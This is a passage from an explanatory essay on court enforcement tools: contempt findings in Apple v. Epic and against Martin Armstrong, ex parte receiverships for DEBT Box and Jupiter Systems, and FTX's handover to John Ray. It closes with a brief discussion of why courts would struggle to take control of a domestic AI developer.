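A defendant can also escape civil contempt by showing that the order was unclear. Courts often ask whether there is a "fair ground of doubt" that the defendant's conduct was wrongful. Jones Day's *Second Circuit Affirms Denial of Contempt Sanctions on Foreign Banks* (2021) describes a case in which this defense succeeded. Trademark owners had obtained orders freezing the assets of hundreds of alleged counterfeiters. Six Chinese banks, which were not parties to the lawsuit, held some of those assets at branches in China and kept providing the account holders with routine services.

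The federal appeals court in New York refused to penalize the banks. Rule 65(d) extends an injunction to outsiders in "active concert or participation" with those it binds, and the court found fair ground for doubt about whether routine services at foreign branches counted as such participation with the counterfeiters. A plaintiff therefore cannot count on a foreign firm to freeze an account as readily as an American bank would if all the firm's contacts with the case are abroad.

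The defense is fair to people who honestly misread an order. It also gives a company with good lawyers a reason to look for conduct the order does not mention, as Apple did.

### Apple's 27 percent

Epic Games, the maker of the video game *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020. Apple took a commission of up to 30 percent when people bought digital goods inside iPhone apps, and it barred developers from directing customers to other ways of paying. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers decided the case without a jury in September 2021. The News International's *Apple vs Epic* notes that Apple won on nine of Epic's ten claims. On the other, she ordered Apple to stop prohibiting developers from including "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that took customers to outside payment systems. She did not mention commissions on outside purchases, because Apple had not allowed such purchases.

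The injunction did not take effect for 28 months because it was stayed during the appeals. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld it in 2023. On January 16, 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal, and the injunction took effect the next day.

Apple used part of this time to plan its response. Judge Milan Smith (2025) described two proposals in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* that the company examined in May 2023, after it lost at the Ninth Circuit. Under the first, Apple would charge no commission on outside purchases but would tightly restrict the design, wording and placement of links. Under the second, it would lift most of those restrictions and charge a 27 percent commission. Apple studied how each would affect its revenue, then combined the first proposal's restrictions with the second's commission.

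A developer paid Apple $3.00 on a $10 purchase inside an app. If the customer instead followed a link and bought from the developer's website within seven days, the developer paid Apple $2.70, plus more than 30 cents to a company that processed the card. Selling through a link therefore cost the developer more than selling inside the app, and Apple's own staff thought the 3 percent discount was too small for many developers to adopt links.

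Apple also measured what it called "breakage", the share of customers who give up partway through an outside purchase because it is less convenient. Above a certain level of breakage, developers would lose more by linking out than they would save. Apple limited developers to plain text links with one of five wordings, allowed each link to appear only once in an app, and banned links from the pages where customers began a purchase. It required static links, so customers had to log in again when they reached the website.

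Anyone who tapped a link saw a full warning that they were about to go to "an external website". Employees quoted in Smith's opinion chose that phrase because it "sounds scary" and used the developer's name instead of the app's to make the screen "even worse". Apple (2026) later attached the opinion to a request to the Supreme Court.

Apple put all of this into effect on the day the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal, and it filed a notice telling Gonzalez Rogers how it had complied. On paper it had complied, because it no longer banned links and the injunction set no maximum price for using them. Epic then had to persuade the judge that Apple was in contempt despite that notice.

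### How long it took to prove contempt

Two months later, Epic asked Gonzalez Rogers to enforce the injunction. She held six days of hearings in May 2024 and heard seven witnesses. According to Smith, Gonzalez Rogers came to suspect that Apple was withholding information about how it had made its decision, and that it had worked out its official reasons afterwards for use in court. She ordered Apple to hand over all its documents about the decision.

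Apple claimed attorney-client privilege over many of the documents, so someone had to review those claims. Apple eventually withdrew or lost most of them. In February 2025 the judge heard five more witnesses over three days, and on April 30 she held Apple in civil contempt.

Apple's internal documents showed the judge whether the 27 percent fee was a price or a barrier, which an outsider could not tell from the figure alone. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Epic Games tells Supreme Court that Apple was rightly held in contempt*, Epic says the judge found that Apple had tried to cover up its reasoning with a "sham" report justifying the fee. Apple says it strongly disagrees with her findings and devoted enormous resources to complying.

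To make Apple comply, Gonzalez Rogers replaced the general language of her 2021 injunction with six specific prohibitions, including a ban on any commission on purchases outside an app. She did not use a daily fine. The new terms worked almost at once, and MacRumors' *Apple Asks Supreme Court to Review App Store Contempt Ruling* (2026) reported that Apple had collected nothing on such purchases in the United States since then. Had the 2021 injunction been this specific, Epic would not have needed the later 15 months of litigation, although the stays would still have delayed the injunction for 28 months. In 2021, however, nobody had yet charged a commission on outside purchases, and she had no evidence of what Apple would do.

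She also referred Apple and one of its senior executives to the local US Attorney's Office for possible criminal sanctions related to perjury, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Federal prosecutors do not have to bring a case after a referral. If they decline to prosecute a criminal contempt, the judge can appoint a private lawyer to do it, but she cannot do this for perjury, which is an ordinary crime.

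### The appeals after the contempt finding

The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding on December 11, 2025. Smith wrote that two of Apple's restrictions on links violated the injunction's exact words, and that the others were designed to defeat it. He treated the 27 percent commission as a prohibition in practice, since almost no developer could profit from a link on those terms. In a footnote he relied on a 1949 Supreme Court decision holding that people who take a "calculated risk" with an injunction must bear the burden of any uncertainty in it.

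But Smith reversed the permanent ban on commissions, for the reason Blackmun had given in *Bagwell*. The ban did not compensate Epic, and Apple could not end it by complying, so it resembled a criminal punishment imposed without a criminal trial. The injunction had forbidden only commissions high enough to deter developers. Smith suggested that Gonzalez Rogers could instead ban all commissions until Apple proposed a reasonable one and she approved it. He also suggested that a committee of technical experts might help her decide what was reasonable, and in the meantime Apple could charge nothing.

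Apple asked the Supreme Court to suspend the proceedings over the new fee. The Court refused in May 2026, as CNA's *Apple asks US Supreme Court to review contempt order* reported, and Apple asked again in August in the *Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Lower-Court Proceedings* (2026). The Court's docket in *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc.* (2026) shows that Justice Kagan paused the proceedings for one day and then denied the request. The Court had already agreed on June 30 to hear part of Apple's appeal, and it scheduled the argument for January 11, 2027.

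The justices will decide whether a court may hold a party in civil contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when the injunction, in the words of the question they accepted, "is silent as to the conduct" at issue. They declined to consider Apple's other argument, that an injunction won by Epic alone should not protect millions of other developers.

Apple has a strong argument on the "spirit" question, because a company that wants to obey an injunction needs to know its limits. Rule 65(d) requires specific wording, and even Smith acknowledged that the text of this injunction does not address commissions. MacRumors quotes Apple's argument that contempt based on "spirit" lets a judge punish anything she dislikes by declaring afterward that it violated the order's purpose.

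A judge writing an injunction cannot foresee every way around it. If contempt covered only the acts she had named, a defendant could try something else each time, and each attempt could take more than a year to litigate. Apple could also have asked Gonzalez Rogers in 2023 whether the injunction allowed a 27 percent commission, since it had the proposal eight months before the injunction took effect. Pan faulted Twitter for not raising its questions about a warrant before the deadline, and it seems reasonable to hold Apple, which had more time and more lawyers, to the same standard.

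The Justice Department has taken a position between the two companies. It asked to join the argument and maintains that the lower courts improperly penalized Apple, according to *DOJ Wants Time In Apple's High Court Contempt Args* (Koenig, 2026). But The News International reported that the department thinks the courts were right to find contempt over some of the link restrictions, including the rule that made developers use plain buttons. So part of the contempt finding could survive even if Apple wins on the commission. The US Attorney's Office that received the criminal referral is also part of the department.

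The Court will probably rule by the summer of 2027, nearly six years after Gonzalez Rogers issued the injunction. Apple won most of its delay through stays before January 2024, which it could get because the order concerned ordinary commerce and the courts saw no emergency. A judge facing a more urgent harm would be less likely to wait.

### Seven years in jail

Martin Armstrong ran several companies, including Princeton Economics International and Princeton Global Management. Judge John Walker wrote in *Armstrong v. Guccione* (2006) that Japanese investors had entrusted the companies with about $3 billion. According to the criminal charges, Armstrong lost nearly $1 billion of it in risky trading and used new investors' money to hide the losses.

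Police arrested Armstrong on September 13, 1999. The same day, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, sued him and his companies in New York. At their request, Judge Lewis Kaplan issued a temporary restraining order that froze the companies' assets, appointed a receiver to collect them, and required Armstrong to turn over all company property. A month later, Judge Richard Owen continued the order as a preliminary injunction.

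The receiver, Alan Cohen, demanded several computers and about $16 million worth of rare coins, gold and antiquities, but Armstrong refused to hand them over. In December Cohen asked Owen to hold Armstrong in contempt. At a hearing on January 7, 2000, Cohen produced invoices, shipping documents and bank records showing that Armstrong had bought the items with company money and received them. Armstrong offered no evidence. His lawyer promised that Armstrong would hand over whatever he had, so Owen gave him another week.

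During that extra week Armstrong returned rare coins worth about $1.1 million, eight boxes of documents, some antiquities and four computers. He had kept some of these in a shed behind his mother's house. He did not return 102 gold bars, 699 gold bullion coins, a bust of Julius Caesar, or rare coins worth $12.9 million. One of the computers was missing its hard drive. A forensic expert testified that someone had erased more than 500 files from another on the morning before Cohen received it. On a third, someone had installed software for deleting files and reset the clock to disguise what had happened.

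On January 14 Owen found Armstrong in contempt and sent him to jail until he complied or showed that he could not. This was 30 days after Cohen's request and four months after the original order.

### Why Armstrong's defenses failed

Armstrong mainly argued that the Fifth Amendment protected him from incriminating himself. Handing over a document can be a kind of testimony, because it confirms that the document exists, that it is genuine and that the person had it. An individual can sometimes refuse to produce personal papers for this reason. Walker explained that an officer cannot refuse to produce a company's records, because the Supreme Court had held in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that the officer holds them on the company's behalf and a company has no right against self-incrimination. But at the officer's criminal trial, prosecutors may not tell the jury that he was the one who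 delivered the documents.

Armstrong replied that he was no longer an officer, because the receiver had taken over all his authority. He had some support for this, since the same appeals court had held in 1999 that employees who left a company before receiving a subpoena could invoke the Fifth Amendment over company documents they still had. Walker answered that Armstrong had been an officer on the day he was ordered to hand over the property, and that appointing a receiver had not ended his relationship with the companies. A court that wants company documents from staff therefore has a reason to order the documents returned before people start to resign.

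A court could order Armstrong to hand over the missing property, including the gold bars, but the Fifth Amendment protected him from having to testify about where it was or who had it.

He also argued that he could not comply, which is a valid defense to civil contempt because jail cannot make someone do the impossible. But the defendant must produce evidence, and his right to remain silent does not relieve him of this burden. Armstrong chose to testify that he had given the missing items to former business associates to pay old debts, but Owen did not believe him. Armstrong had no supporting documents and called no witnesses. One associate stated in writing that Armstrong had agreed to pay $10 million to the associate's trust, but did not state that the trust had received it.

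Finally, Armstrong claimed that the court had no power to hold him for so long. Walker traced the power to jail people until they obey back to fifteenth-century English courts. He concluded that Congress had given the lower federal courts the same power when it created them in 1789, so Armstrong's confinement did not violate a statute against detaining citizens without Congress's authority. Another federal statute limits confinement to 18 months for witnesses who refuse to testify or provide other information. The court held that this limit did not free Armstrong, because he had been refusing to hand over gold and coins as well as records.

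### What jail recovered

Confinement for civil contempt has no fixed end, but it is allowed only as a way to make the defendant comply. Once it has no realistic chance of doing that, it becomes a punishment. Owen held periodic hearings to check whether confinement might still persuade Armstrong, and each time he decided that it might. The appeals court repeatedly declined to review those rulings because they were not final. The court also suggested that Armstrong would be more likely to give in once he had run out of appeals. This reasoning is hard to refute, because five years of silence could mean either that a defendant is close to giving in or that he has nothing to hand over.

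The threat of jail had recovered only some documents, antiquities and coins, with the coins worth about 7 percent of what Cohen had demanded. The Southern District of New York's *SEC v. Princeton Economic Intern. Ltd.* (2001) lists the gold bars, bullion coins and ancient coins as still missing, although Cohen had written to Armstrong and his lawyers at least 14 times offering to help retrieve them. In November 2006, after Armstrong had been confined for nearly seven years, Walker described him as still defying the court.

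Armstrong pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud in August 2006. He asked the Supreme Court to review his confinement, and the Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* argued against review. In April 2007 a new judge ended the civil confinement, and Armstrong began a five-year prison sentence for the fraud.

Nobody outside Armstrong's circle could tell whether he was protecting hidden wealth or had told Owen the truth. If he still had the missing $15 million, he was in effect earning about $2 million for each year he spent in jail, which some people would accept. Coercive jail works on people who have what the court wants and value their freedom more than keeping it. Cohen had legal authority over the companies' property throughout, but he still had to find it.

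## DEBT Box and Jupiter Systems: receivers appointed at the government's request

Martin Armstrong's companies had a receiver on the day the government sued them. In 2023 a judge in Utah appointed one for DEBT Box, a cryptocurrency company, two days after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed its complaint. He had heard only the SEC's side, and 70 days later he ended the receivership because the agency could not show that the emergency it had described was real. In 2026 a judge in Washington, D.C., heard both sides before putting a receiver in charge of Jupiter Systems, a Chinese-owned maker of video display equipment in California. The appointment came 106 days after the lawsuit began. Three weeks later, the receiver warned that Jupiter was about to run out of cash.

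### A receiver in two days

DEBT Box was the trade name of Digital Licensing Inc. According to Fortune (2023), the SEC alleged that the project had defrauded investors of nearly $50 million by selling them unregistered securities called "node licenses". Chief Judge Robert Shelby of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah recounted what happened next in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Digital Licensing et al* (2024), the ruling in which he penalized the SEC.

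The SEC filed its complaint against 18 people and companies under seal on Wednesday, July 26, 2023. It also asked for an ex parte TRO, an asset freeze, and a temporary receiver for DEBT Box. The case reached Shelby on Thursday, and he held a hearing on Friday with only the SEC present.

Judge Shelby came to the hearing ready to deny the SEC's application. The SEC had argued that it needed to show only that it was likely to win and that the defendants were reasonably likely to repeat the wrong. Shelby replied that the federal appeals court for Utah does not allow relaxed versions of the four-part injunction test. The application did not argue that irreparable harm was likely, or address the balance of hardship or the public interest. He proposed to deny it and let the agency file again under the right test.

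The SEC's lawyer, Michael Welsh, asked to argue the missing parts aloud, and Shelby agreed after a recess to consider it. Welsh first told him that the defendants had closed around 33 bank accounts "in the last 48 hours". The claim suggested that they knew about the investigation and were moving money out of reach during the hearing. Shelby later called it the most important evidence of irreparable harm. He granted the TRO, froze the assets and appointed Josias Dewey, a partner at the law firm Holland & Knight, as temporary receiver of DEBT Box and its affiliates.

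Shelby's first order lasted ten days, and he wrote in it that he expected to renew it unless someone objected. Nobody objected for 46 days, until the DEBT Box defendants asked him to dissolve the TRO on September 12, the day the fourth version was due to expire. iX Global, the company that marketed the licenses, filed its own request two days later. Shelby renewed the order twice more while the two sides exchanged arguments, and it stayed in force much longer than the 28 days that Rule 65 usually allows. He dissolved it at a hearing on October 6, 24 days after the first objection, and ended the receivership apart from a short handover.

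### What the SEC had told the judge

By then the defendants had shown that the SEC's account of an emergency was wrong in almost every detail.

| What the SEC claimed | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|
| The defendants had closed about 33 bank accounts in the 48 hours before the hearing. | No account closed in those 48 hours, or at any time in July. The total over several years was 24, and banks had closed at least half of them. |
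| In June, iX Global had closed its main US accounts and cashed out more than $720,000. | The bank closed the accounts. iX Global put the money in a credit union based in Sandy, Utah. |
| The defendants were moving investors' money abroad. | The last transfer to the United Arab Emirates that the SEC knew of took place in December 2022. |
| DEBT Box was moving to Abu Dhabi in order to evade US securities law. | One defendant, answering a viewer's question in an hour-long video, had said that Abu Dhabi's rules were clearer and that the company's operations were already there. |
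| The defendants had blocked SEC staff from their social media pages. | The SEC had no direct evidence of this, and it had kept its investigation secret. |

The claim about the 48 hours began as a misunderstanding, according to the SEC. Its investigators had phoned banks in the two days before the hearing and heard that some accounts were closed. During the recess a staff lawyer, Laurie Abbott, passed this on to Welsh without realizing that the SEC already knew about those closures. Welsh then told Shelby that the closures themselves had happened in the last 48 hours. Abbott noticed the mistake immediately but kept quiet because she had little courtroom experience and, by her account, did not think the point was material.

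Welsh learned the truth in September, when he read the request to dissolve the TRO and questioned his colleagues. The SEC still did not correct the record. It told Shelby that two accounts had been "substantially drained of assets", and said this was consistent with what Welsh had told him in July. Shelby noted that balances in the defendants' accounts had gone both up and down, and that the SEC had no clear evidence that anyone had misused the money.

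The SEC apologized, assigned new lawyers and ordered training for its enforcement staff. It maintained that its lawyers had presented inferences as facts but had not intended to mislead anyone. Shelby rejected this explanation because the SEC regularly asks for emergency orders, and its lawyer had reminded him of that experience in the application. He concluded that the SEC had hidden how weak its inferences were because it knew he would otherwise refuse the order. In March 2024 he found that it had acted in bad faith and called its conduct a "gross abuse of the power entrusted to it by Congress".

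Shelby was careful at the first hearing. He knew the correct test, doubted the SEC's application and remarked on how extraordinary it is to use such a power against people who cannot answer. The SEC's own exhibits showed where iX Global's money had gone, but he had only a day with the file, and nobody in the courtroom had a reason to show him the relevant page. The absent defendants knew who had closed their accounts and could have told him quickly.

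Because the other side is absent from an ex parte hearing, the lawyer who appears must disclose every important fact, including those that hurt the client. This safeguard works badly when the lawyers are convinced they are pursuing a fraud. Abbott thought Welsh's mistake did not matter because the SEC had other evidence of "an ongoing fraudulent offering", although no court had yet decided there was one.

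### Who paid for the mistake

Shelby ordered the SEC to pay the legal fees and costs that resulted from the TRO and the receivership. The U.S. District Court for the District of Utah's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2024), issued on May 28, set amounts that total $1,821,824. DEBT Box's main law firm received about $565,000 for 708 hours of work, and Dewey's team received about $747,000.

The receivership therefore cost almost $10,700 a day, even though the team charged reduced rates and waived its fees for the handover. About a third of Dewey's award went to forensic accountants, data analysts and blockchain specialists. Receivers usually draw their fees from the property they control, so without the sanction the defendants could have paid for a receivership that should never have begun.

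The SEC argued that sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the government without its consent, protected it from paying anything. Shelby answered that Congress had given that consent in the Equal Access to Justice Act, which makes the government liable for legal fees on the same terms as other litigants. He added that the SEC had relied on three criminal cases and failed to mention binding decisions against it.

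iX Global also asked for its business losses, but Shelby limited the sanction to fees and costs. The defendants had no security to claim against either, because the plaintiff was a federal agency. Shelby could award the fees under his inherent powers only because he found bad faith. A merely negligent agency would have escaped that sanction, so a company that loses its customers because of an honest government mistake may recover very little.

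Shelby took no position on whether DEBT Box had defrauded anyone. Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Digital Licensing et al* reported that he allowed the SEC to bring the case again, over the defendants' objections. The SEC could still be right about the fraud, but it had no basis for claiming that the money would be gone within days.

Judges have continued to grant such orders since this episode. In October 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, obtained a TRO, an asset freeze and a temporary receiver one day after suing a group of companies. In a 2026 case, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California granted the FTC the same three measures in its *Order re Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order with Asset Freeze*. This procedure suits suspected frauds because money can disappear within hours and an agency can usually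 document past transactions with bank records. A plaintiff seeking an ex parte order against a technology company would more often have to rely on predictions, which a judge would find harder to check without hearing from the company.

### How the government came to sue Jupiter's owner

Jupiter Systems makes processors and software that combine many video feeds on one large wall of screens. The Wire China's *Behind the Screens* (2026) described Jupiter as a company of about 30 employees in the San Francisco Bay Area that had sold its products to every branch of the US military. The Army uses Jupiter's software in 40 systems. In February 2020 Suirui, a videoconferencing company in Beijing, bought Jupiter for $7.5 million without telling the US government.

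The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its members come from departments such as Defense, State, Energy and Justice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) explains that most buyers may choose whether to report a purchase. The government generally cannot reopen a reported deal once CFIUS has cleared it, but it can review an unreported deal at any time.

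CFIUS can negotiate or impose conditions that reduce a risk, such as limits on what the owner may see. It can also refer a deal to the President, who may prohibit it even years after it closed. He must first find that there is credible evidence that the foreign buyer "might take action that threatens to impair the national security", and that other laws do not give him enough power to prevent it. Courts may not review those findings. If the buyer disobeys, the attorney general can ask a federal court to enforce the President's order.

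CFIUS first contacted Jupiter in March 2024. By the end of that year it had decided that hostile changes to Jupiter's products could expose government data or disable critical systems. It also worried that China Mobile, a state-owned company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, held 8.9 percent of Suirui. CFIUS offered to let Suirui keep Jupiter as a passive owner if its access to Jupiter's products and data was restricted, cybersecurity was independently audited and American citizens held the top jobs. Suirui and Jupiter rejected those terms in January 2025 and stopped talking to the committee. CFIUS opened a formal review in April and concluded that conditions would no longer be enough.

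On July 8, 2025, President Trump ordered Suirui to give up all its interests in Jupiter within 120 days. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2026), officials extended the deadline twice, the second time until February 3, 2026. They warned Suirui they would consider another extension only if it sent them the full terms of a sale by January 20. Suirui missed both dates, and the government sued on February 9.

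| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First contact to presidential order | March 27, 2024 to July 8, 2025 | 468 |
| Presidential order to final deadline | July 8, 2025 to February 3, 2026 | 210 |
| Final deadline to lawsuit | February 3 to 9, 2026 | 6 |
| Lawsuit to receiver | February 9 to May 26, 2026 | 106 |

The court accounted for only 13 percent of this time. The rest went on questions, negotiations and extensions that the government granted because it preferred a voluntary sale. Suirui claimed that it could not sell freely. Its chief executive, Shu Cheng, told American officials that he reported to the Chinese authorities after every meeting and had to satisfy both governments. A Jupiter executive, Matt Pestana, testified that Suirui had turned down an offer of less than $10.5 million from NanoLumens, an American company, because Suirui did not think Beijing would approve. NanoLumens'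 chief executive told The Wire China that the two sides had only "limited exploratory discussions".

### Control as the risk

The government asked for a receiver to run Jupiter until the court decided the case. Because the request was not ex parte, Suirui could file its arguments and Judge Amir Ali could hear witnesses from both sides. He granted the request on May 26, 2026, the first time a court had appointed a receiver to enforce a presidential divestment order.

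The two sides disputed little about the first part of the injunction test, the government's likelihood of success. Both accepted that Ali could not review the President's findings and that Suirui still owned Jupiter. The companies' remaining argument was that CFIUS had violated their right to due process by giving them summaries of its evidence instead of the unclassified evidence itself. They relied on *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), in which the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, required the government to tell the parties its concerns and let them respond.

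The government replied that Ali could not consider this argument, because the statute sends challenges to the D.C. Circuit. According to the Congressional Research Service, he disagreed and held that a defendant may raise a constitutional defense when the government sues to enforce an order. But he decided that the companies had received enough information. The committee's letters had disclosed its concerns and the unclassified evidence behind them, and the companies had been able to answer.

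On irreparable harm, the companies pointed out that Suirui had owned Jupiter for six years and that the government had shown no harmful conduct in that time. They also argued that an agency that waits so long cannot believe the danger is imminent. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026), Ali rejected the argument about delay because the government had followed an orderly process and sued promptly after the last deadline. He also held that the government could not get an injunction merely by asserting that harm was likely, even though courts could not review the President's findings.

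Yet he did not require proof that Suirui had spied on anyone or tampered with a product. Chinese law can oblige Suirui to share information with the state, and Jupiter's equipment is inside American military systems. Ali found that Suirui's control itself created the danger, because it gave the company the opportunity to compromise those systems.

This reasoning makes it easier for a plaintiff to show that harm is likely, as *Winter* requires. Ali in effect treated exposure to the risk as a harm that was already happening, so the government did not have to show that sabotage was probable. He could rely on a presidential finding and a statute that is concerned only with what a foreign owner "might" do. A plaintiff without such a statute could make the same argument but would have to persuade a judge that exposure to a risk counts as irreparable harm.

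The evidence about Suirui's conduct was mixed. Pestana told the court that Suirui had watched Jupiter's finances but had not tried to access its software or technical data. Sidney Rittenberg Jr., a former chief executive, told The Wire China that Shu had wanted the software code and customer data and that Rittenberg had refused to hand them over. Jupiter's former head of sales said Suirui gained access to the whole system after Rittenberg left. Asked in court whether there had been a breach, a CFIUS official said she could not discuss it without revealing classified information. Ali's approach did not require him to decide which account was true.

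He found that the public interest favored the government for the same reason. In weighing the hardship to each side, he agreed with the companies that a receiver could disrupt the business, drive away customers and staff, and reduce Jupiter's value. But he considered the damage partly Suirui's own doing, because it had been given many chances to sell on its own terms.

### Why monitoring was not enough

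A judge should not appoint a receiver if a milder measure will do, and here a milder measure already had a track record. A week after the President's order, Jupiter began restricting access to its systems. It cut off access for two people who worked for both companies, including its own chief executive, Jay Xia. Officials met with the companies weekly and visited the headquarters. In December 2025 and again in March 2026, part of the Defense Department bought Jupiter's processors for a military installation.

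Those purchases are the best argument against Ali's conclusion. If the military was willing to install new Jupiter equipment while Suirui still owned the company, the controls had presumably reassured someone. Ali still decided that monitoring, reporting or more time would not work, because each left Suirui in control. A monitor can report what a company's managers do, but the owner can still choose and replace them. Suirui had also turned down a similar arrangement that the government offered in 2024 and 2025, which made it hard for the company to ask a judge for one later.

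Ali also noted that Congress had authorized forced sales, which are more drastic than a temporary receivership. Under his order, Suirui lost control of Jupiter's operations but remained its owner until a final decision. He adopted most of the government's proposed terms. The defendants had insisted that Suirui should keep control and had proposed no changes to those terms, so in his view they had largely given up their chance to narrow the receiver's powers.

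Suirui and Jupiter appealed within three days (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Suirui And Jupiter Systems Appeal Injunction, Receiver Order*). They asked Ali to stay the receivership during the appeal, and he refused on June 3. He repeated that Suirui's control posed a continuing risk and blamed its delays for most of the harm to the business. A week later, in their answer to the complaint, the companies argued that the receivership went further than any legitimate security concern required. The Wire China reported that they also asked the court to remove the receiver.

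### What happened to the business

The receiver, Bradley Sharp, runs the restructuring firm Development Specialists. On May 27, the day after his appointment, he emailed Jupiter's employees to say that he had taken control of its operations and assets. There is no sign that anyone in California resisted him. In a statement on May 29, Jupiter Systems (2026) told customers that its people were still in place and that it was "operating as usual".

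On June 17 Sharp reported to the court that Jupiter would run out of cash by the middle of July. He had been in charge for only 22 days, so he is unlikely to have caused the whole problem. During the earlier negotiations, Xia had told officials that the company had enough money for only two more weeks. Jupiter had also lost some government business in the autumn of 2025, when the Air Force suspended its purchases, citing the President's order, which was meant to protect the government's equipment.

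A receiver can change who runs such a company, but he still has to find money. Suirui had little reason to lend to a business it no longer controlled, and it was in difficulty in China, where former employees were claiming unpaid wages and courts had frozen shares belonging to Shu and his wife. A customer considering a new system meant to last for years would want to know who would own the supplier, and Sharp could not settle this while the parties were still arguing over the forced sale.

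On August 9, after the July date had passed, The Wire China's *Jupiter's Descent* (2026) described Jupiter as close to bankruptcy and its ownership as still in dispute. The D.C. Circuit does not appear to have ruled on the appeal by early October. If Jupiter closes before the court rules, Suirui would not get back a working business even if it won. The government would have removed the Chinese owner, but the military would have lost the supplier that maintains the equipment.

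### Why a domestic AI developer would be harder to take over

The government won control of Jupiter under a law that applies to foreign investment. If an American company with American owners trains a dangerous AI model, CFIUS has no deal to review. The committee can review some minority foreign investments in companies with critical technology, so it might force a foreign shareholder out of an AI developer, but the same managers would still run the company.

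Ali also did not have to decide the hardest question, which was whether Suirui was a threat. The President had already found that it was, and under the law nobody could ask Ali to decide otherwise. A court asked to take over a domestic developer would probably have to hear experts who disagreed and decide for itself whether the company's work was dangerous enough to justify a takeover. The developer would also lack Suirui's record of missing deadlines in a presidential order for seven months, which hurt Suirui on every part of the test where Ali had some discretion.

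Jupiter was also easy to separate from its owner. The danger came from people in Beijing, while the roughly 30 employees who knew how to make the product were in California and had no evident reason to resist a receiver. At an AI developer, the executives a court might want to remove may be close to the researchers whose help a receiver would need.

The national security argument helped the government against Suirui, but an American developer that supplies the armed forces could make the same argument in its own defense, as the Navy did in *Winter*. The administration might also side with the developer.

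## FTX: new management through bankruptcy

John J. Ray III took control of FTX in November 2022, less than three days after the company's outside lawyers learned that it was in financial trouble. Ray had run several large failed companies, including Enron. The government needed 106 days to put a receiver in charge of Jupiter Systems, a far smaller business. Ray could take over so quickly because FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, agreed to hand the company over.

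Bankman-Fried signed a document that made Ray chief executive, and Ray then used his new powers to put FTX into Chapter 11 bankruptcy. No court took part in the handover. Judge John Dorsey of the federal bankruptcy court in Delaware began to supervise Ray only after the bankruptcy filing. Ray was never a court-appointed trustee, though some accounts describe him as one.

### From a news article to bankruptcy in nine days

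FTX ran one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges, where customers deposited money and digital coins to trade. Bankman-Fried also owned 90 percent of Alameda Research, a trading firm that had secretly used those deposits. On November 2 the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda held a large amount of FTT, a token that FTX issued. Four days later Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its FTT, and other holders rushed to sell theirs.

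Customers then tried to withdraw their money, and withdrawals reached $6 billion in three days, according to ION Analytics' *New FTX CEO alleges ‘complete failure of corporate controls’*. On the morning of November 7, Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that "FTX is fine". Andrew Dietderich, a partner at FTX's outside law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, assured another company's lawyer that FTX was "rock solid". Later that day FTX was looking for emergency funding, according to *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (2024), the result of Cleary's investigation for the bankruptcy court. Dietderich has said he learned of the problem the next morning, and Cleary found no evidence to the contrary.

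The table gives the rest of the sequence in Eastern time. It combines Cleary's account with sworn statements by Mosley (2022), a restructuring adviser, and by Ray (2022), in *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions*.

| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| November 8 | Sullivan & Cromwell learns of the financial trouble. The general counsel of the main exchange company resigns. |
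| November 9 | By now FTX has stopped customer withdrawals. A senior lawyer at its US exchange reports a gap in the accounts to regulators. FTX hires the restructuring firm Alvarez & Marsal to prepare a bankruptcy. |
| November 10 | The Bahamian securities commission freezes the assets of an FTX subsidiary there, and a liquidator takes charge of it. |
| November 11, just after midnight | The directors of two Australian subsidiaries hand them to administrators. |
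| November 11, about 4:30 a.m. | Bankman-Fried resigns and gives his powers to Ray. |
| November 11, later | Ray authorizes Chapter 11 petitions for most of the group. Thieves begin to drain its digital wallets. |
| November 14 | The parent company of the US exchange files its own petition. |
| November 17 | Ray gives the court his first account of what he has found. |

### One signature

A board of directors normally chooses a company's chief executive. Many FTX companies had never held a board meeting, and Bankman-Fried owned enough of the shares to sign over control of the whole group by himself. He held about 53 percent of the US exchange's parent and about 75 percent of the company behind the international exchange. To Ray's knowledge, no outside investor owned more than 2 percent of any part of the group.

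Senior people at FTX negotiated with Bankman-Fried through the night of November 10. He consulted several lawyers, including his father, a Stanford law professor, and a team from Paul, Weiss, and the final document included changes his side had asked for. The document gave Ray all corporate powers, including those to appoint new directors and file for bankruptcy. Ray (2022), in *Testimony of Mr. John J. Ray III*, told Congress it was immediately clear to him that Chapter 11 was the best way to save what value remained. His first official act was to authorize the bankruptcy petitions, which Cleary (2024) described as voluntary in a court filing.

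Sullivan & Cromwell had recommended Ray as chief restructuring officer, a specialist who usually works alongside a company's existing chief executive. By the time Bankman-Fried signed, Ray was to replace him as chief executive. Cleary could not establish who made that change or why. The firm's lawyers told him that Bankman-Fried had no experience of restructuring, but Cleary pointed out that companies hire restructuring officers for that reason. Ray said he was not involved in the decision.

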